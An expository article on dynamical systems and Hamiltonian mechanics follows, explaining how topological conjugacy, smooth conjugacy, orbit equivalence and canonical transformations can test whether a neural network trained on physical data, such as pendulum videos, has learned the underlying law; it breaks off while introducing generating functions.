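# Canonical transformations and topological conjugacy as tests of whether a network has learned a physical law

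## Dynamical systems, Hamiltonian mechanics and the states inside a network

Topological conjugacy and canonical transformation are two mathematical criteria for whether two descriptions of a moving system describe the same system. Topological conjugacy comes from dynamical systems theory, which studies anything that changes over time by a fixed rule. Canonical transformation comes from Hamiltonian mechanics, the form of classical physics that derives motion from positions, momenta and energy. Each allows a change of coordinates between the two descriptions, under its own conditions. These criteria are useful in machine learning because a neural network trained on physical data may store what it learns in coordinates that physicists would not normally choose.

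Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, trained networks on videos of nine physical systems, including a swinging pendulum. Given two consecutive frames, the network had to predict the next two. Each frame held 49,152 numbers, although two numbers, the angle of the arm and its angular velocity, describe the pendulum's state completely. The predictions were accurate, even though the network had not been given any angles. Suppose such a network predicted the pendulum perfectly, but nobody could find a unit in it whose activity followed the angle or the momentum. Would it have learned the pendulum's law?

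A network could have learned a law that relates angle to momentum even if it has neither variable, because those variables are a choice. Martini, Abdelaleem and colleagues point out in *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics from high-dimensional observations* (2026) that physics fixes the space of a system's states only up to a smooth, invertible change of coordinates, and that the same method trained from two random starting points may present the same dynamics in coordinates that look very different. But a network might also predict well in a way that has little to do with the law, and a useful test has to detect this.

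### State, flow and phase space

The state of a system is the set of numbers that, together with any present input, determines its future without the past history. Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, apply this definition to both neural networks and neurons. A single photograph of a pendulum does not give its state, because an arm at 20 degrees may be rising or falling. Even the right number of variables may not specify the state. Chen and colleagues suggest kinetic and potential energy as an alternative pair for the pendulum, but strictly these do not determine its state. An arm rising through 20 degrees and one falling through it at the same speed have the same two energies, but a moment later the first has slowed down and the second has sped up.

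For a rigid rod of length L, swinging from one end without friction, *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) gives the equations of motion

θ′ = Ω,  Ω′ = −(3g/2L) sin θ,

where θ is the angle from hanging, Ω the angular velocity, g the acceleration of gravity and a prime the rate of change. Solving them from every possible starting state gives the flow, the rule φₜ that carries each state to the state it reaches after time t. A flow has two defining properties: φ₀ leaves every state where it is, and flowing for time s and then for time t is the same as flowing for s + t. If one looks only at regular intervals Δt, as a camera does, the flow becomes a map, a single rule F that one applies over and over. This map is what a step-ahead predictor approximates, as Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues note in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems* (2025).

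For a mass on a spring the flow has an exact formula. With position x, velocity v and natural frequency ω₀, and no damping,

x(t) = x₀ cos ω₀t + (v₀/ω₀) sin ω₀t,
v(t) = v₀ cos ω₀t − ω₀x₀ sin ω₀t.

The same formula applies to a pendulum that swings only a little, with θ and Ω in place of x and v. For a half-metre rod, the frequency √(3g/2L) is about 5.4 radians per second, or one swing back and forth every 1.16 seconds.

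Phase space is the space of all states, and the paths through it show how a system behaves. An equilibrium is a state that the flow leaves in place. The pendulum has two equilibria, a stable one hanging at rest and an unstable one balanced upright. A periodic orbit is a path that returns to its starting state after a fixed time and then repeats. Every motion of the spring is a periodic orbit that traces an ellipse around the resting state, and all these orbits take the same time. The pendulum's phase space is a cylinder rather than a plane because the angle wraps around. Swings trace closed loops around the hanging equilibrium, and wider swings take longer. Full rotations go around the cylinder in either direction. The boundary between swings and rotations, called the separatrix, runs into the upright equilibrium.

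### Hamilton's equations

Hamiltonian mechanics gets all of this from one function. It describes a system by positions q and matching momenta p, and by a function H(q, p), the Hamiltonian, which for the systems here is the total energy. The motion then follows from Hamilton's equations:

q′ = ∂H/∂p,  p′ = −∂H/∂q.

For a mass m on a spring of stiffness k, H = p²/2m + kq²/2. For the rod, the position is θ and the momentum is p = IΩ, where I = mL²/3 is the rod's moment of inertia, and

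H = p²/2I + (mgL/2)(1 − cos θ).

The first of Hamilton's equations gives θ′ = p/I = Ω. The second gives p′ = −(mgL/2) sin θ, and dividing by I gives the equation of motion above. Hamilton's equations also imply that energy is conserved, because H changes at the rate (∂H/∂q)q′ + (∂H/∂p)p′, and the two terms cancel when we substitute the equations for q′ and p′. Each orbit therefore stays on a curve of constant H. A one-kilogram, half-metre rod has about 4.9 joules when it stands upright at rest, so it swings back and forth at lower energies and rotates all the way around at higher ones.

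Hamilton's equations do not keep their form in arbitrary coordinates. *Identify then Realize* (Li, Moyer and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general form, called port-Hamiltonian, x′ = (J − R)∇H, where x is the whole state, ∇H is the vector of slopes of H, J is an antisymmetric matrix that moves energy around, and R is a symmetric matrix that can only remove it. Setting R = 0 conserves H. If J is also the constant matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), the result is Hamilton's equations for one position and one momentum. The general form survives every smooth, invertible change of coordinates only if J and R may vary from state to state. The textbook equations therefore hold only in special coordinates, and there is no particular reason to expect a network to learn those.

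### Which numbers in a network count as its state

To compare a network with a pendulum one first has to say what moves inside the network. The answer depends on the architecture.

A recurrent network keeps a hidden vector h, which it updates at each step by hₜ₊₁ = F(hₜ, xₜ), where xₜ is the current input. Its prediction is yₜ = G(hₜ). While the network receives measurements as input, they partly determine how h changes. If each prediction is instead fed back as the next input, the network evolves on its own by hₜ₊₁ = F(hₜ, G(hₜ)). This is a map from hidden states to hidden states, the same kind of map as the pendulum's. A plain feedforward network keeps nothing between evaluations, so it has no dynamics unless its outputs are fed back as inputs.

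Other models have an encoder, which compresses observations into a short latent vector, and often a decoder, which turns the vector back into observations. Their internal dynamics are the step from one latent vector to the next. Martini and colleagues built a model for pendulum videos with an encoder but no decoder. The encoder turns two consecutive frames of 28 × 28 pixels into two numbers z, and a second network predicts a small increment, so that the next latent state is on average z + μ(z). They trained the model only to make its latent vectors informative about their own future. The resulting latent space was a ring, with the angle running around it and the angular velocity varying along the radius. Both equilibria were in the right places, and swings and rotations occupied separate regions. This result comes from the best of ten training runs, and the errors grew substantially when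 they iterated the latent step. They do not claim that the model reproduced the pendulum's periods correctly.

Chen and colleagues' video predictor has more than one latent step that could be tested. It encodes the present frames into a latent vector of 8,192 or 64 numbers and decodes that vector into the next frames, so a full latent step means decoding the vector and encoding the result. Chen and colleagues also compressed the vector to two numbers and trained a separate network to advance those two directly. Anyone testing such a model has to say which step they are testing.

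A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, has no designated hidden state of this sort. Duthé and colleagues studied one-layer transformers that read the last n observations and predict the next. In closed loop, one drops the oldest observation and appends the prediction, so the state is the window and the dynamics are the map from each window to the next. The theory of delay coordinates, covered in a later section, explains why a window of past positions can stand in for a velocity. As Duthé and colleagues stress, nothing in training ties the transformer's internal vectors to the physical state. When the context grows without limit, as in ordinary text generation, the state gains an entry at every step and can never return to an earlier value. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, therefore applies statements about loops only to the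 recent part of the context.

As Farid sets out, a transformer runs through all its layers to generate each token, so one time step of the modelled system corresponds to the whole stack rather than a single layer. Each layer does resemble a small step of a numerical solver, because it adds an update to the vectors it receives. But each layer also has its own weights. *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) formulates depth as a different map at every layer, applied to the representation of the whole sequence, whereas the pendulum obeys the same rule at every moment.

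A transformer's depth also does not have to grow in proportion to the time it covers. Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, had transformers of one to five layers predict a spring's next position and velocity, and the time step did not shrink as layers were added. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, proved that a transformer can reproduce T steps of a finite-state machine with far fewer than T layers, and found that ordinary training produces such shortcuts. *In-Context Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems with Transformers* (2025) shows that, for these systems, a depth that grows only as the logarithm of the context length can be enough for accurate prediction. A transformer might still use its layers to split one time step into smaller ones, but that would describe how it computes the step, which would still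 run from one window to the next.

### Why a probe can miss a variable

Researchers usually look for physics in a network with a probe, a small model trained to read a chosen quantity from the network's frozen activations. A linear probe can use only a weighted sum of activations plus a constant. *LiND-JEPA* (2026) treats linear probes as tests of whether information is linearly accessible, and nonlinear probes as tests of whether it is present at all, perhaps in entangled form. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) gives an argument for linear probes. For networks that predict by adding an increment to the present state, it bounds the linear probe's error by two terms, the network's prediction error and the curvature of the dynamics. Because of the curvature term, a linear probe can do badly on a network that predicts well if the physics is strongly nonlinear.

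A disguised spring makes this exact. Measure velocity in units that make y = v/ω₀, so that the state (x, y) moves around a circle. Let a network hold the two numbers

a = x,  b = y + 4x².

The coordinates a = x and b = y + 4x² preserve all the information about the spring's state, since y = b − 4a², and a network that uses them can predict its motion forever without error. Yet on an orbit of amplitude 1, the best linear probe for the velocity y explains only 20 percent of its variance, because the term 4x² contributes four times as much variance to b as y does. A probe that can also use a² explains all of it.

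Trained networks can also encode physical variables in forms that linear methods miss. When Chen and colleagues linearly compressed their 8,192-number latent vector to its two leading principal components, a five-layer network could recover the pendulum's angle from them only to within about 20 degrees. With the two variables from their nonlinear compression, the error was about 6 degrees. In *Physics-informed Discovery of State Variables in Second-Order and Hamiltonian Systems* (2024), the first learned variable of a pendulum followed cos 2θ, which has zero correlation with θ if the arm swings equally to both sides. In the ring that Martini and colleagues found, no weighted sum of the two latent coordinates can equal the angle, because the angle has to jump by a full turn somewhere on the ring. Even their simplest probe therefore expanded the coordinates nonlinearly before its linear readout.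 Li and colleagues report a model of pendulum video that still explained 99.6 percent of the variance 50 steps ahead, though its latent axes were neither position nor momentum. To compute that score, they first had to fit a nonlinear translation to the physical variables.

A network can sometimes solve a task without encoding the expected quantity. Kantamneni and colleagues consider the task y = wx, which relates acceleration to position for an undamped spring. Given x₁, y₁ and x₂, a network can compute w = y₁/x₁ and multiply it by x₂. It can also compute x₂/x₁ and multiply it by y₁, which gives the same correct answer without computing w. Their smaller transformers often did not encode w. Although w is a constant of the law and not part of the state, a probe for a state variable could fail for the same reason.

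A probe can also recover a variable that the network's dynamics do not use. It reads one instant at a time, so it does not test how one instant leads to the next, which is what a law of motion describes. In *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (2026), four of six untrained models passed a probe threshold that the same researchers had relied on before. Intervening on the activations gives stronger evidence. Kantamneni and colleagues rewrote hidden states in 25 transformers to make them behave as if w were 0.5, and the change worked fully in 4, partly in 5 and not at all in 16.

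### The commuting square

The later tests compare steps instead. Picture a square. At the top left is the pendulum's state now, and at the top right its state one step later; the physical rule f runs along the top edge. Below them are the network's state now and its state one step later, with the network's own rule g along the bottom edge. Down both sides runs the coordinate map h, the candidate translation from physical states to network states. There are two ways to get from the top left corner to the bottom right: step and then translate, or translate and then step. The square commutes if both ways arrive at the same place from every starting state x:

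h(f(x)) = g(h(x)).

The disguised spring passes the conjugacy test. With a time step of a quarter period, f sends (x, y) to (y, −x). Applying f to (1, 1) gives (1, −1), which the translation h(x, y) = (x, y + 4x²) sends to (1, 3). Translating (1, 1) first gives (1, 5). The network's rule sends (a, b) to (b − 4a², −a + 4(b − 4a²)²), so it sends (1, 5) to (1, 3) as well. The two orders agree from every other starting point too, and the 20 percent score of a linear probe for velocity does not affect this result.

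Li and colleagues write the same condition for an encoder as T∘η = η∘F, where F is the sampled physical flow, η maps physical states to latent states, and T is the latent step. Their theorem assumes this condition, but training does not guarantee it.

The translation h also has to be the same at every step. If it could change with time, one could match almost any sequence of states to any other by choosing a new translation at each step. Cotler, Tai and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Populations of Neural Networks via Dynamical Model Embedding*, impose this requirement when they train one recurrent network to imitate the hidden states of many others. Even with a fixed translation, the square can commute for a network that has learned nothing. If h sends every state to zero and g leaves zero where it is, both routes end at zero. Training might have moved towards this result if Cotler and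 colleagues had translated the given networks' states into those of the imitator, because it could have shrunk both the translation and the imitator's dynamics towards zero. They avoided this by translating in the opposite direction, onto hidden states that training could not alter. Topological conjugacy rules it out by definition, because it requires h to be continuous and to have a continuous inverse.

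## Topological conjugacy, smooth conjugacy and orbit equivalence

How much a commuting square proves depends on which coordinate maps we allow. A map that can stretch and twist states without limit can match systems that a physicist would consider different, but far fewer systems match if the map must be differentiable. Dynamical systems theory uses three standard relations, which differ in how smooth the map must be and whether it must preserve the timing of motion along trajectories.

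### The three definitions

Let φₜ be the flow of one system and ψₜ the flow of another. A topological conjugacy is a coordinate map h from the states of the first onto the states of the second that is continuous, has a continuous inverse, and satisfies

h(φₜ(x)) = ψₜ(h(x)) for every state x and every time t.

For discrete-time systems with update rules f and g, the condition is the commuting square h(f(x)) = g(h(x)). Checking one step from every state is enough, because applying the condition n times gives h(fⁿ(x)) = gⁿ(h(x)).

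A smooth conjugacy is a topological conjugacy for which h and its inverse both have continuous derivatives. Suppose the two flows come from the differential equations x′ = F(x) and y′ = G(y). Differentiating the condition with respect to time at t = 0 then gives

Dh(x) F(x) = G(h(x)),

where Dh(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of h. Rauch, in *Conjugacy*, proves that this equation is equivalent to the condition on the flows. It means that substituting y = h(x) turns one set of equations into the other by the chain rule, which is what physicists ordinarily mean by a change of variables.

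Orbit equivalence keeps the continuous map but lets the clocks differ. In the definition of Berger and Wynne (2018), in *On the classification of finite-dimensional linear flows*, the condition is

h(φₜ(x)) = ψₛ(h(x)), with s = τ(t, x),

where τ(t, x) increases with t for every starting state x. The paths have to match, and so does the direction of travel, but the speed may differ from path to path and from point to point.

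Every smooth conjugacy is a topological conjugacy, and every topological conjugacy is an orbit equivalence with τ(t, x) = t. Not every orbit equivalence is a topological conjugacy, however, and not every topological conjugacy is smooth. The names vary. Berger and Wynne also use "flow equivalence", which allows a single rescaling of time, τ = αt, for the whole system. *On Matching, and Even Rectifying, Dynamical Systems through Koopman Operator Eigenfunctions* (Bollt, Li and colleagues, 2018) uses "orbit equivalence" for the case τ = t, which other authors call conjugacy.

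### The logistic and tent maps

The logistic map f(x) = 4x(1 − x) and the tent map g both send the interval from 0 to 1 onto itself. The tent map doubles y if y is at most 1/2, and otherwise sends y to 2(1 − y). One graph is a parabola and the other consists of two straight lines, but the coordinate map

h(x) = (2/π) arcsin √x

makes them topologically conjugate. Start at x = 0.2. Stepping first gives f(0.2) = 0.64, which translates to about 0.590. Translating first gives about 0.295, which the tent map doubles to 0.590.

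To see that this works from every starting point, write the translation in reverse, as x = sin²(πy/2). Then

4x(1 − x) = 4 sin²(πy/2) cos²(πy/2) = sin²(πy).

If y is at most 1/2, sin²(πy) is the logistic state that translates to 2y. If y is larger, sin²(πy) equals sin²(π(1 − y)), which translates to 2(1 − y). The expressions 2y and 2(1 − y) are the two branches of the tent map.

If h is known, one can solve a problem in the easier system and use h to carry the answer over to the other. The tent map takes 2/7 to 4/7, then to 6/7, then back to 2/7. Converting these three numbers with h gives a cycle of the logistic map, approximately 0.188, 0.611 and 0.950. Finding this cycle directly would require solving an equation of degree eight.

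The two maps are not smoothly conjugate. The slope of h is 1/(π√(x(1 − x))), which becomes infinite at both ends of the interval, and no other choice of h avoids the problem. A conjugacy has to send the fixed point 0 of the logistic map to one of the tent map's two fixed points, 0 and 2/3. Differentiating h(f(x)) = g(h(x)) at 0 gives h′(0)f′(0) = g′(h(0))h′(0), so if h′(0) is finite and not zero, f′(0) must equal g′(h(0)). But the logistic map has slope 4 at 0, while the tent map has slopes 2 and −2 at its fixed points. Inside the interval, h is smooth with nonzero slope, so the product of the slopes along a cycle there is the same for both maps. For the three-step cycle, it is 8.

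### Differences that a topological conjugacy ignores

Let one quantity decay by x′ = −x and another by y′ = −2y. The first halves every 0.69 units of time and the second every 0.35. The map h(x) = sign(x)x² is a topological conjugacy between them. The first flow multiplies x by e⁻ᵗ, so it multiplies h(x) by e⁻²ᵗ, as the second flow does. The map accounts for the difference in speed without rescaling time, because while x falls from 1 to 1/2, h(x) falls from 1 to 1/4. Rauch gives the corresponding power of x for any two rates of the same sign, so for a single decaying quantity, topological conjugacy determines only the sign of the rate.

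The loss is more surprising in two dimensions. Take a mass on a spring, with mass and stiffness both equal to 1, and two amounts of friction:

x″ + 0.2x′ + x = 0 and x″ + 3x′ + x = 0.

Trying solutions e^(λt) gives a quadratic equation for λ in each case, whose roots are the eigenvalues of the system. With the weaker friction they are about −0.1 ± 0.995i. The real part gives the rate of decay and the imaginary part gives the frequency. The mass therefore passes its resting point every 3.16 units of time, and each swing is about 27 percent smaller than the one before. With the stronger friction the eigenvalues are about −0.38 and −2.62, so the mass returns slowly to rest and passes the resting point at most once.

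These two systems are topologically conjugate, and we can use their energy to construct the coordinate map h. With velocity v, the energy (x² + v²)/2 falls at the rate 0.2v² in the first system and 3v² in the second. Away from rest, the velocity is zero only for an instant, so the energy strictly decreases. Every path other than the resting state therefore crosses the circle x² + v² = 1 exactly once in both systems. If the first system reaches a state a time t after crossing the circle at w, h maps that state to the one the second system reaches from w after the same time t. The time t is negative if the crossing is still to come. In symbols, h(φₜ(w)) = ψₜ(w), and h leaves the resting state in place.

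Running the first system for a further time s replaces t by t + s on both sides, so the square commutes. The map is also continuous at the resting state, because a state close to rest crossed the circle long ago, and the second system also brings every point of the circle close to rest after a long time. Rauch uses the same argument, with an ellipse in place of the circle, to prove that any two linear systems of the same dimension whose solutions all decay to rest are topologically conjugate.

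Topological conjugacy therefore does not preserve whether a damped spring oscillates. The weakly damped mass crosses the line x = 0 infinitely often, and h maps that line to a curve that winds infinitely many times around the resting state. The strongly damped system crosses this curve infinitely often, though its position changes sign at most once.

The Hartman–Grobman theorem extends this to a nonlinear system x′ = F(x) near an equilibrium x*. The system's linear approximation there has the matrix A = DF(x*), which contains the partial derivatives of F at x*. If no eigenvalue of A has a real part of zero, the equilibrium is called hyperbolic, and the nonlinear system is topologically conjugate to the linear one in some neighbourhood of x*. Together with the result for linear systems, this means that the numbers of decaying and growing directions determine the behaviour near a hyperbolic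 equilibrium up to topological conjugacy.

A half-metre rod balanced upright has eigenvalues of about ±5.4 per second, and a ten-metre rod has eigenvalues of about ±1.2 per second. Both have one growing and one decaying direction, so their dynamics near the upright position are topologically conjugate. They are also topologically conjugate to any other two-dimensional system near an equilibrium with one direction of each kind, including systems that don't involve gravity.

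The theorem does not apply to a frictionless pendulum hanging at rest, because the eigenvalues there are imaginary (about ±5.4i). Rauch shows why by adding a small inward or outward push to an undamped spring, proportional to the cube of the distance r from rest, so that r′ = εr³. The linear approximation at rest is the same undamped spring for every ε, but states spiral inwards if ε is negative and outwards if positive.

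Topological conjugacy is much stricter about undamped motion. Berger and Wynne prove that two linear flows are topologically equivalent only if they have the same numbers of decaying and growing directions and their remaining parts agree up to a linear change of coordinates and one rescaling of time. Without the rescaling, undamped frequencies must match exactly. If rescaling is allowed, linear flows in the plane fall into eight topological classes, one of which contains every damped spring, whatever its friction. The smooth relation divides the same flows into infinitely many classes. Berger and Wynne also prove that no smooth map can match two linear flows whose eigenvalues are not proportional, such as the two damped springs above, even if one ignores timing.

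### What a smooth conjugacy preserves

If x* is an equilibrium of the first system, then ψₜ(h(x*)) = h(φₜ(x*)) = h(x*), so h(x*) is an equilibrium of the second. To compare their eigenvalues, let A and B be the matrices of slopes at the two equilibria and let P = Dh(x*). Differentiating the conjugacy condition with respect to the state gives P e^(tA) = e^(tB) P. Differentiating this with respect to time at t = 0 gives

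PA = BP, or B = PAP⁻¹.

Matrices related in this way have the same eigenvalues. For the two decaying quantities, the equation is −P = −2P, so P must be zero, but a smooth conjugacy needs an invertible P. The map sign(x)x² has slope zero at the origin, and its inverse has infinite slope there. The two rates can differ because the map fails to be a smooth conjugacy at this one point.

Equal eigenvalues do not guarantee a smooth conjugacy. A free particle, with x′ = v and v′ = 0, has two eigenvalues of zero, as does a system in which nothing moves. Rauch uses the matrices of these two systems to show that eigenvalues alone do not determine whether linear systems are smoothly conjugate.

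The conjugacy h also preserves the periods of periodic orbits. If x first returns to itself under φ after time T, then ψ_T(h(x)) = h(φ_T(x)) = h(x), so h(x) also returns to itself after time T. It cannot return sooner, because if it did, the same argument applied to the inverse of h would show that x returns sooner too.

A smooth conjugacy also preserves the orbit's Floquet multipliers, which describe how small displacements from the orbit change over one period. They are the eigenvalues of the matrix M = Dφ_T(x), which maps a small displacement from x to the displacement one period later, to first order. One multiplier is always 1 because a displacement along the orbit returns unchanged. If the others are all smaller than 1 in absolute value, nearby paths converge to the orbit. Differentiating h(φ_T(x)) = ψ_T(h(x)) at x gives PM = NP, where N is the corresponding matrix in the second system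 and P is now Dh(x), so the two orbits have the same multipliers.

The Van der Pol oscillator, x″ − μ(1 − x²)x′ + x = 0, shows how restrictive smooth conjugacy is. Its resting state is unstable, and every other path approaches a single periodic orbit. Andrew He (2026), in *Neural Vector Field Transformations*, considers whether a smooth map could carry it onto a simpler system with the same qualitative behaviour, which rotates at a constant rate while its radius obeys r′ = r(λ₀ − r²). For μ = 1.5, small displacements from the oscillator's resting state grow at the rate 0.75, so a smooth conjugacy requires λ₀ = 0.75. Near its periodic orbit, the simpler system then contracts at the rate 2λ₀ = 1.5, while the Van der Pol oscillator contracts at 1.684 on average. No smooth conjugacy therefore exists, even if the rotation rate is adjusted to match the periods. He gives the simpler system separate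 adjustable parameters for these rates, because a network that learns only the coordinate map could never correct a mismatch.

Conserved quantities carry over too. If H is constant under the second flow, then H(h(φₜ(x))) = H(ψₜ(h(x))) = H(h(x)), so H∘h is constant under the first. The way the period changes from orbit to orbit also carries over if one labels the first system's orbits by H∘h. If one uses each system's own energy instead, the two curves of period against energy may differ, because h can send an orbit with an energy of 1 joule to one with an energy of 5 joules.

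Most of these arguments do not use the derivative of h, so they also hold when h is merely continuous. Such a map still preserves equilibria, periodic orbits and their periods, and whether an equilibrium attracts nearby states. It also preserves conserved quantities, although H∘h may no longer be differentiable. It does not in general preserve eigenvalues or Floquet multipliers.

| | Smooth conjugacy | Topological conjugacy | Orbit equivalence |
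|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibria and periodic orbits | same | same | same |
| Conserved quantities | carry over | carry over as continuous functions | carry over as continuous functions |
| Periods | same | same | may differ |
| Eigenvalues at equilibria | same | may differ | may differ |
| Floquet multipliers | same | may differ | may differ |

### Matching paths without matching time

The simplest orbit equivalence maps every state to itself. Multiplying the right-hand side of x′ = F(x) by any positive function of the state makes the system follow the same paths in the same direction at different speeds.

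Under orbit equivalence, a swinging pendulum is the same as a spring, because the orbits of both are closed loops around a resting state. A continuous map can pair each loop of the pendulum with a loop of the spring, wider loops with wider ones, and pair points on them by the fraction of the period that has passed since the rightmost point. This map carries every swing onto an orbit of the spring. But the half-metre rod's period rises from 1.16 seconds for small swings to about 1.37 seconds for swings out to 90 degrees, while the spring's stays fixed. Topological conjugacy preserves periods, so the two systems are not topologically conjugate. A test based on orbit equivalence would therefore pass a network that was trained on pendulums but had learned a spring.

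An even looser match connects springs with planets. *Darboux inversions of the Kepler problem* (2022) traces it back to MacLaurin, who published it in 1742. Let a point w move in the complex plane under a spring force, w″ = −Cw, so that it traces an ellipse with the centre of force in the middle. Hall and Josić, in *Alternative Universes and Complex Analysis*, prove that its square, z = w², follows an orbit under inverse-square gravity if one also changes the clock. Let gravity's time T run at the rate dT/dt = |w|². Write w̄ for the complex conjugate of w, so that |w|² = ww̄, and keep primes for the spring's own time. Then

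dz/dT = 2ww′/(ww̄) = 2w′/w̄,

and differentiating again, with w″ = −Cw, gives

d²z/dT² = −2(|w′|² + C|w|²)/(ww̄³) = −4E z/|z|³.

Here E = (|w′|² + C|w|²)/2 is the spring's energy, which stays constant. The last expression is Newton's law of gravitation for a sun at the origin whose pull has strength 4E.

For example, if C = 1 and w = 2 cos t + i sin t, then squaring w gives z = 1.5 + 2.5 cos 2t + 2i sin 2t. This is an ellipse centred at 1.5 with half-axes of 2.5 and 2, so one focus is at the origin, where the sun is. The spring's energy is 2.5, so the sun's pull has strength 10. The planet's time runs four times as fast as the spring's when the planet is farthest from the sun, and at the same rate when it is nearest. The planet completes an orbit in about 7.85 units of its own time, while the spring completes one in 6.28 units of its time.

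The correspondence is not an orbit equivalence. The map is two-to-one, since w and −w have the same square, so the planet goes round twice while the spring goes round once. A spring orbit that passes through the centre becomes a planetary orbit that hits the sun at infinite speed. The correspondence also holds for only one energy level at a time. Doubling the size of a spring orbit quadruples E, so the corresponding planet orbits a sun with four times the pull. In the other direction, as Horvathy (2014) stresses in *The laws of planetary motion, derived from those of a harmonic oscillator*, each planetary orbit gets its own oscillator, whose frequency depends on the planet's energy. The change of clock also depends on the path, so it is not a change of units for time.

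For one spring and one sun, the match includes only spring orbits whose energy is a quarter of the sun's strength. Hall and Josić calculate that the matching planets all have energy −2C. Planets with equal energy around the same sun have equal major axes and equal periods. The match at that energy level therefore leaves out how the period grows with the size of the orbit, which is Kepler's third law.

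### Why Smale preferred the topological relation

The mathematician Stephen Smale argued for the looser relations in *Differentiable Dynamical Systems* (1967), a survey that set much of the field's later agenda. He wanted to sort systems into classes that numerical and algebraic invariants could distinguish. A system is stable if it stays in its class under every sufficiently small change to its rule. For his classification, Smale wanted stable systems to be dense, so that every system would have stable ones arbitrarily close to it.

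Smooth conjugacy preserves the eigenvalues at a fixed point, so even a tiny change to the rule moves the system to another class if it shifts an eigenvalue. Smale therefore called it "too fine". Topological conjugacy is less sensitive, because a hyperbolic fixed point keeps its numbers of growing and decaying directions under small changes. But the stable systems, those that stay in the same class under any small change, are not dense. Smale then asked for a match only on the nonwandering states, those near which the system keeps returning. For flows he also replaced topological conjugacy with orbit equivalence, because topological conjugacy preserves periods and a small change can alter a period. Foreman and Gorodetski (2022), in *Anti-classification Results for Smooth Dynamical Systems*, later proved that even a topological classification is impossible in general.

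Smale's reasons concern the classification of all smooth systems, and he treated Hamiltonian systems separately. A Hamiltonian map in two dimensions preserves area, so it may act as a rotation near a fixed point, as a frictionless pendulum does near the bottom of its swing. Such a fixed point is not hyperbolic, and the map generally still acts as a rotation there after small changes that preserve area. Smale wrote that almost nothing had been done to extend his programme to Hamiltonian systems.

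### The case for the finer relation in testing a law

Someone checking whether a network has learned a law has a different purpose from Smale's. The damped spring x″ + cx′ + kx = 0, with unit mass, friction c and stiffness k, illustrates the argument for smooth conjugacy.

Premise 1: The values of c and k are part of the law, as well as the fact that the mass comes to rest.

Premise 2: A test of whether a network has learned the law should fail a network that has learned different values.

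Premise 3: Any two damped springs with positive c and k are topologically conjugate.

Premise 4: A smooth conjugacy preserves the two eigenvalues, and these determine both constants, since c = −(λ₁ + λ₂) and k = λ₁λ₂.

Conclusion: Topological conjugacy is too weak a test for this law, and smooth conjugacy can detect the errors that it misses.

Premises 3 and 4 are mathematical results, so only premises 1 and 2 are open to dispute. Whether premise 1 holds depends on the question. If a researcher only wants to know whether a network has learned that friction brings the mass to rest, the topological relation is the right one, and the smooth relation would fail networks for irrelevant reasons. But researchers who ask whether a network has learned a law of motion usually mean more than this. A test that treats every damped spring as the same system would not help an engineer who needs to know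 whether a car's suspension will bounce after a bump.

Premise 2 is harder to defend as it stands. A trained network never has exactly the right constants, and one with friction of 0.2001 instead of 0.2 would fail an exact test of smooth conjugacy, just as a network with friction of 3 would. This is Smale's complaint in practical form. It is a good reason to measure how far apart the eigenvalues are instead of only checking whether they agree, and a later section covers systems that are nearly conjugate. But it does little to justify going back to the topological relation, which avoids the problem by discarding the constants altogether.

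An intermediate condition requires only that h stretch or shrink distances near the resting state by no more than some fixed factor. This preserves the overall rate of decay, because a bounded factor cannot turn e⁻ᵗ into e⁻²ᵗ for all time, but it does not preserve the frequency. In suitable coordinates the weakly damped spring has r′ = −0.1r and θ′ = −0.995. Replacing θ by θ − 9.95 ln r stops the rotation, so every state moves straight to rest, yet this twist changes distances by at most a factor of about ten. The twist is continuous at the resting state but not differentiable there, so only the full smooth condition rules it out.

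The argument is weaker for systems without friction. A topological conjugacy already preserves the period of every orbit, and for an undamped spring the period determines the frequency, which is the only constant in its equation of motion. It also preserves the period of each swing of a pendulum. The main thing a smooth conjugacy adds for the pendulum is that it preserves the rate at which the rod begins to fall from near the upright position.

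## Canonical transformations and what they preserve

A smooth conjugacy pairs each closed orbit with one of the same period, but it can pair a small orbit with one of almost any size. Canonical transformations are more restrictive because they must preserve area in phase space. That area matters in Hamiltonian mechanics because the rate at which energy grows with the area inside an orbit determines the orbit's period.

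### The condition on the Jacobian

Write the state as z = (q, p), and let Ω be the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). (It has nothing to do with angular velocity, for which the first section used the same letter.) Hamilton's equations then read z′ = Ω∇H. The same matrix also measures area. Two small displacements u and v from a state span a parallelogram of area

uᵀΩv = u_q v_p − u_p v_q,

with a sign that depends on which way one turns from u to v. This rule for assigning oriented areas is the symplectic form.

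A coordinate change from (q, p) to (Q, P) has a Jacobian M, the matrix of partial derivatives of the new coordinates with respect to the old. It turns u into Mu and v into Mv, so the new area is uᵀMᵀΩMv. The old and new areas agree for every pair of displacements exactly when

MᵀΩM = Ω.

A canonical transformation is a coordinate change that satisfies this condition at every state.

With one position and one momentum, MᵀΩM equals Ω times the determinant of M, so the condition is det M = 1. The disguised spring in the first section, with a = x and b = y + 4x², satisfies this condition because its Jacobian has rows (1, 0) and (8x, 1), so its determinant is 1. Replacing q by −q and leaving p alone keeps the size of every area but fails the condition, because the determinant is −1. This map turns the clockwise motion of a spring in phase space into anticlockwise motion.

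With more degrees of freedom, the symplectic form adds up the oriented areas of a parallelogram's projections onto the planes (q₁, p₁), (q₂, p₂) and so on. Preserving this sum is a stricter condition than preserving volume. For example, doubling q₁ and halving q₂ preserves four-dimensional volume, but it doubles areas in the first plane and halves them in the second, so the change is not canonical.

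Canonical transformations preserve the form of Hamilton's equations. Let K be the old energy H written in the new coordinates Z = (Q, P). The chain rule gives Z′ = Mz′ = MΩ∇H and ∇H = Mᵀ∇K, so Z′ = MΩMᵀ∇K. The condition on M also implies MΩMᵀ = Ω, so Z′ = Ω∇K.

### Generating functions

Most pairs of functions Q(q, p) and P(q, p) fail the condition. A generating function produces pairs that satisfy it automatically. Take a function F(q, P) of the old position and the new momentum, and set

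p = ∂F/∂q,  Q = ∂F/∂P.

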